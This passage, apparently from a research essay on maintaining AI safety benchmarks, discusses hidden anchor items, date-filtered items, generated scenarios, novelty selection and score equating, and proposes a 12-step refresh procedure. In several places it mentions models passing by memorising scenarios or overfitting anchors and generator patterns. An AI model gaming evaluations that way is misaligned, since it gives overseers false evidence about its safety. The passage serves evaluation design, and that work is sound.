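Akhtar and colleagues recommend rotating hidden subsets of items, despite finding no clear benefit from privacy alone. Hidden items are most useful as anchors, because anchors must last for several versions and a leak would distort every later comparison. Testers can also expose fewer anchors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recovered the scores of several safety benchmarks from about ten prompts per model, choosing each prompt based on the model's earlier answers. But ten prompts would be far too few to detect a fault in one narrow area.

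Another option is to date every item and test a model only on items written after its training ended. This works well for newly published programming problems and questions about recent events. It is less useful for testing refusals, because a request to forge a sick note is much the same in any year.

A tester can also generate a new suite for every test. Anthropic's Bloom, an open-source tool released in December 2025, starts from a description of a behaviour, such as flattering the user. Language models then write scenarios to bring out that behaviour, run them on the model under test and grade the results. The scenarios can differ each time, so a model can't pass by memorising them.

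Generating fresh scenarios reduces the need for equating. If the generator and its settings stay the same, two sets of scenarios should differ in difficulty only by chance, because both are random samples from one source. But a model can learn the patterns of a generator that never changes. If the tester replaces the generator, the new scenarios may be harder or easier, and the tester needs anchors or old models to compare the scores.

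Akhtar and colleagues also found that expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of a similar age. They mention another promising design, in which people keep adding new adversarial examples to a benchmark. Neither point isolates the effect of refreshing the items, and expert-written items may simply be harder.

These methods could work with novelty search, which only chooses among candidates. The candidates could be prompts written by experts, sent by users last month or generated by a tool like Bloom.

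### A possible refresh procedure

A tester could combine these ideas as follows. Researchers have tried some of the steps separately, mostly on capability tests, but none of the studies described so far tests the whole procedure.

1. **Set aside anchors.** Choose about 100 prompts of each main kind, covering the full range of difficulty, and keep them private. Habba and colleagues tested this on general benchmarks but not on safety suites.
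2. **Retire items.** Stop counting prompts that every current model passes or that no longer separate models, but keep running them to catch new faults. MLCommons plans to retire items by similar measures and has not reported how well this works.
3. **Look for gaps.** For each kind of failure that matters, count the prompts that would reveal it and that current models pass. If there are only a few, add more. Yadav's calculation shows why this is necessary, but Yadav did not test whether filling the gaps improves detection.
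4. **Collect candidates.** Use several generators, human authors and real conversations, so that the new prompts don't all share one style.
5. **Check that the candidates are valid.** Have people decide whether a model should comply with each request before any search can exploit a mistake.
6. **Select half of the new items for novelty.** Run the candidates on a panel of models that nobody will rank with the suite. Keep those whose outcome patterns differ most from the archive, provided that at least one model reliably passes and one reliably fails. If every model passes, fall back on labels or wording. No study has tested this step over successive versions of a safety suite.
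7. **Select the other half at random.** Draw these items from the same valid candidates. If the novel half reveals no more distinct weaknesses than the random half, the extra work of novelty selection isn't worthwhile. Random testing did well enough in Sorokin and colleagues' study to make this comparison necessary.
8. **Rerun everything that was selected.** Use fresh responses, and have a second judge or a person check the failures. This removes many of the items that were selected because of luck or a judge's mistake.
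9. **Link the new version to the old one.** Run the anchors and new items on older models as well as current ones, and estimate the new items' difficulty while holding the anchors' values fixed. If an old model does much better on the new items than their estimated difficulty predicts, suspect that the current models have overfitted the anchors.
10. **Check the judge.** Have it grade a fixed set of old responses again. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a check of this kind with 20 essays caught four of the five shifts that followed a change of model version.
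11. **Report several scores.** Give the equated score, the score for each category, the refusal rate on harmless prompts, and a separate score for novel items that don't fit the scale. Weight failures by how common and how severe they are only when estimating risk in real use.
12. **Replace some anchors.** Promote a few well-behaved new items to anchors, and run them alongside the old anchors for at least one version before retiring any.

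Replacing anchors is also risky, because each link between versions adds some error. If the errors are independent and each link has a standard error of 2 points, a comparison across four links has a standard error of 4 points. Habba and colleagues found that their errors stayed low as they added datasets, but they never retired an anchor. A suite that replaces its anchors can reduce the error by keeping a few from the first version, as long as nobody has trained on them.
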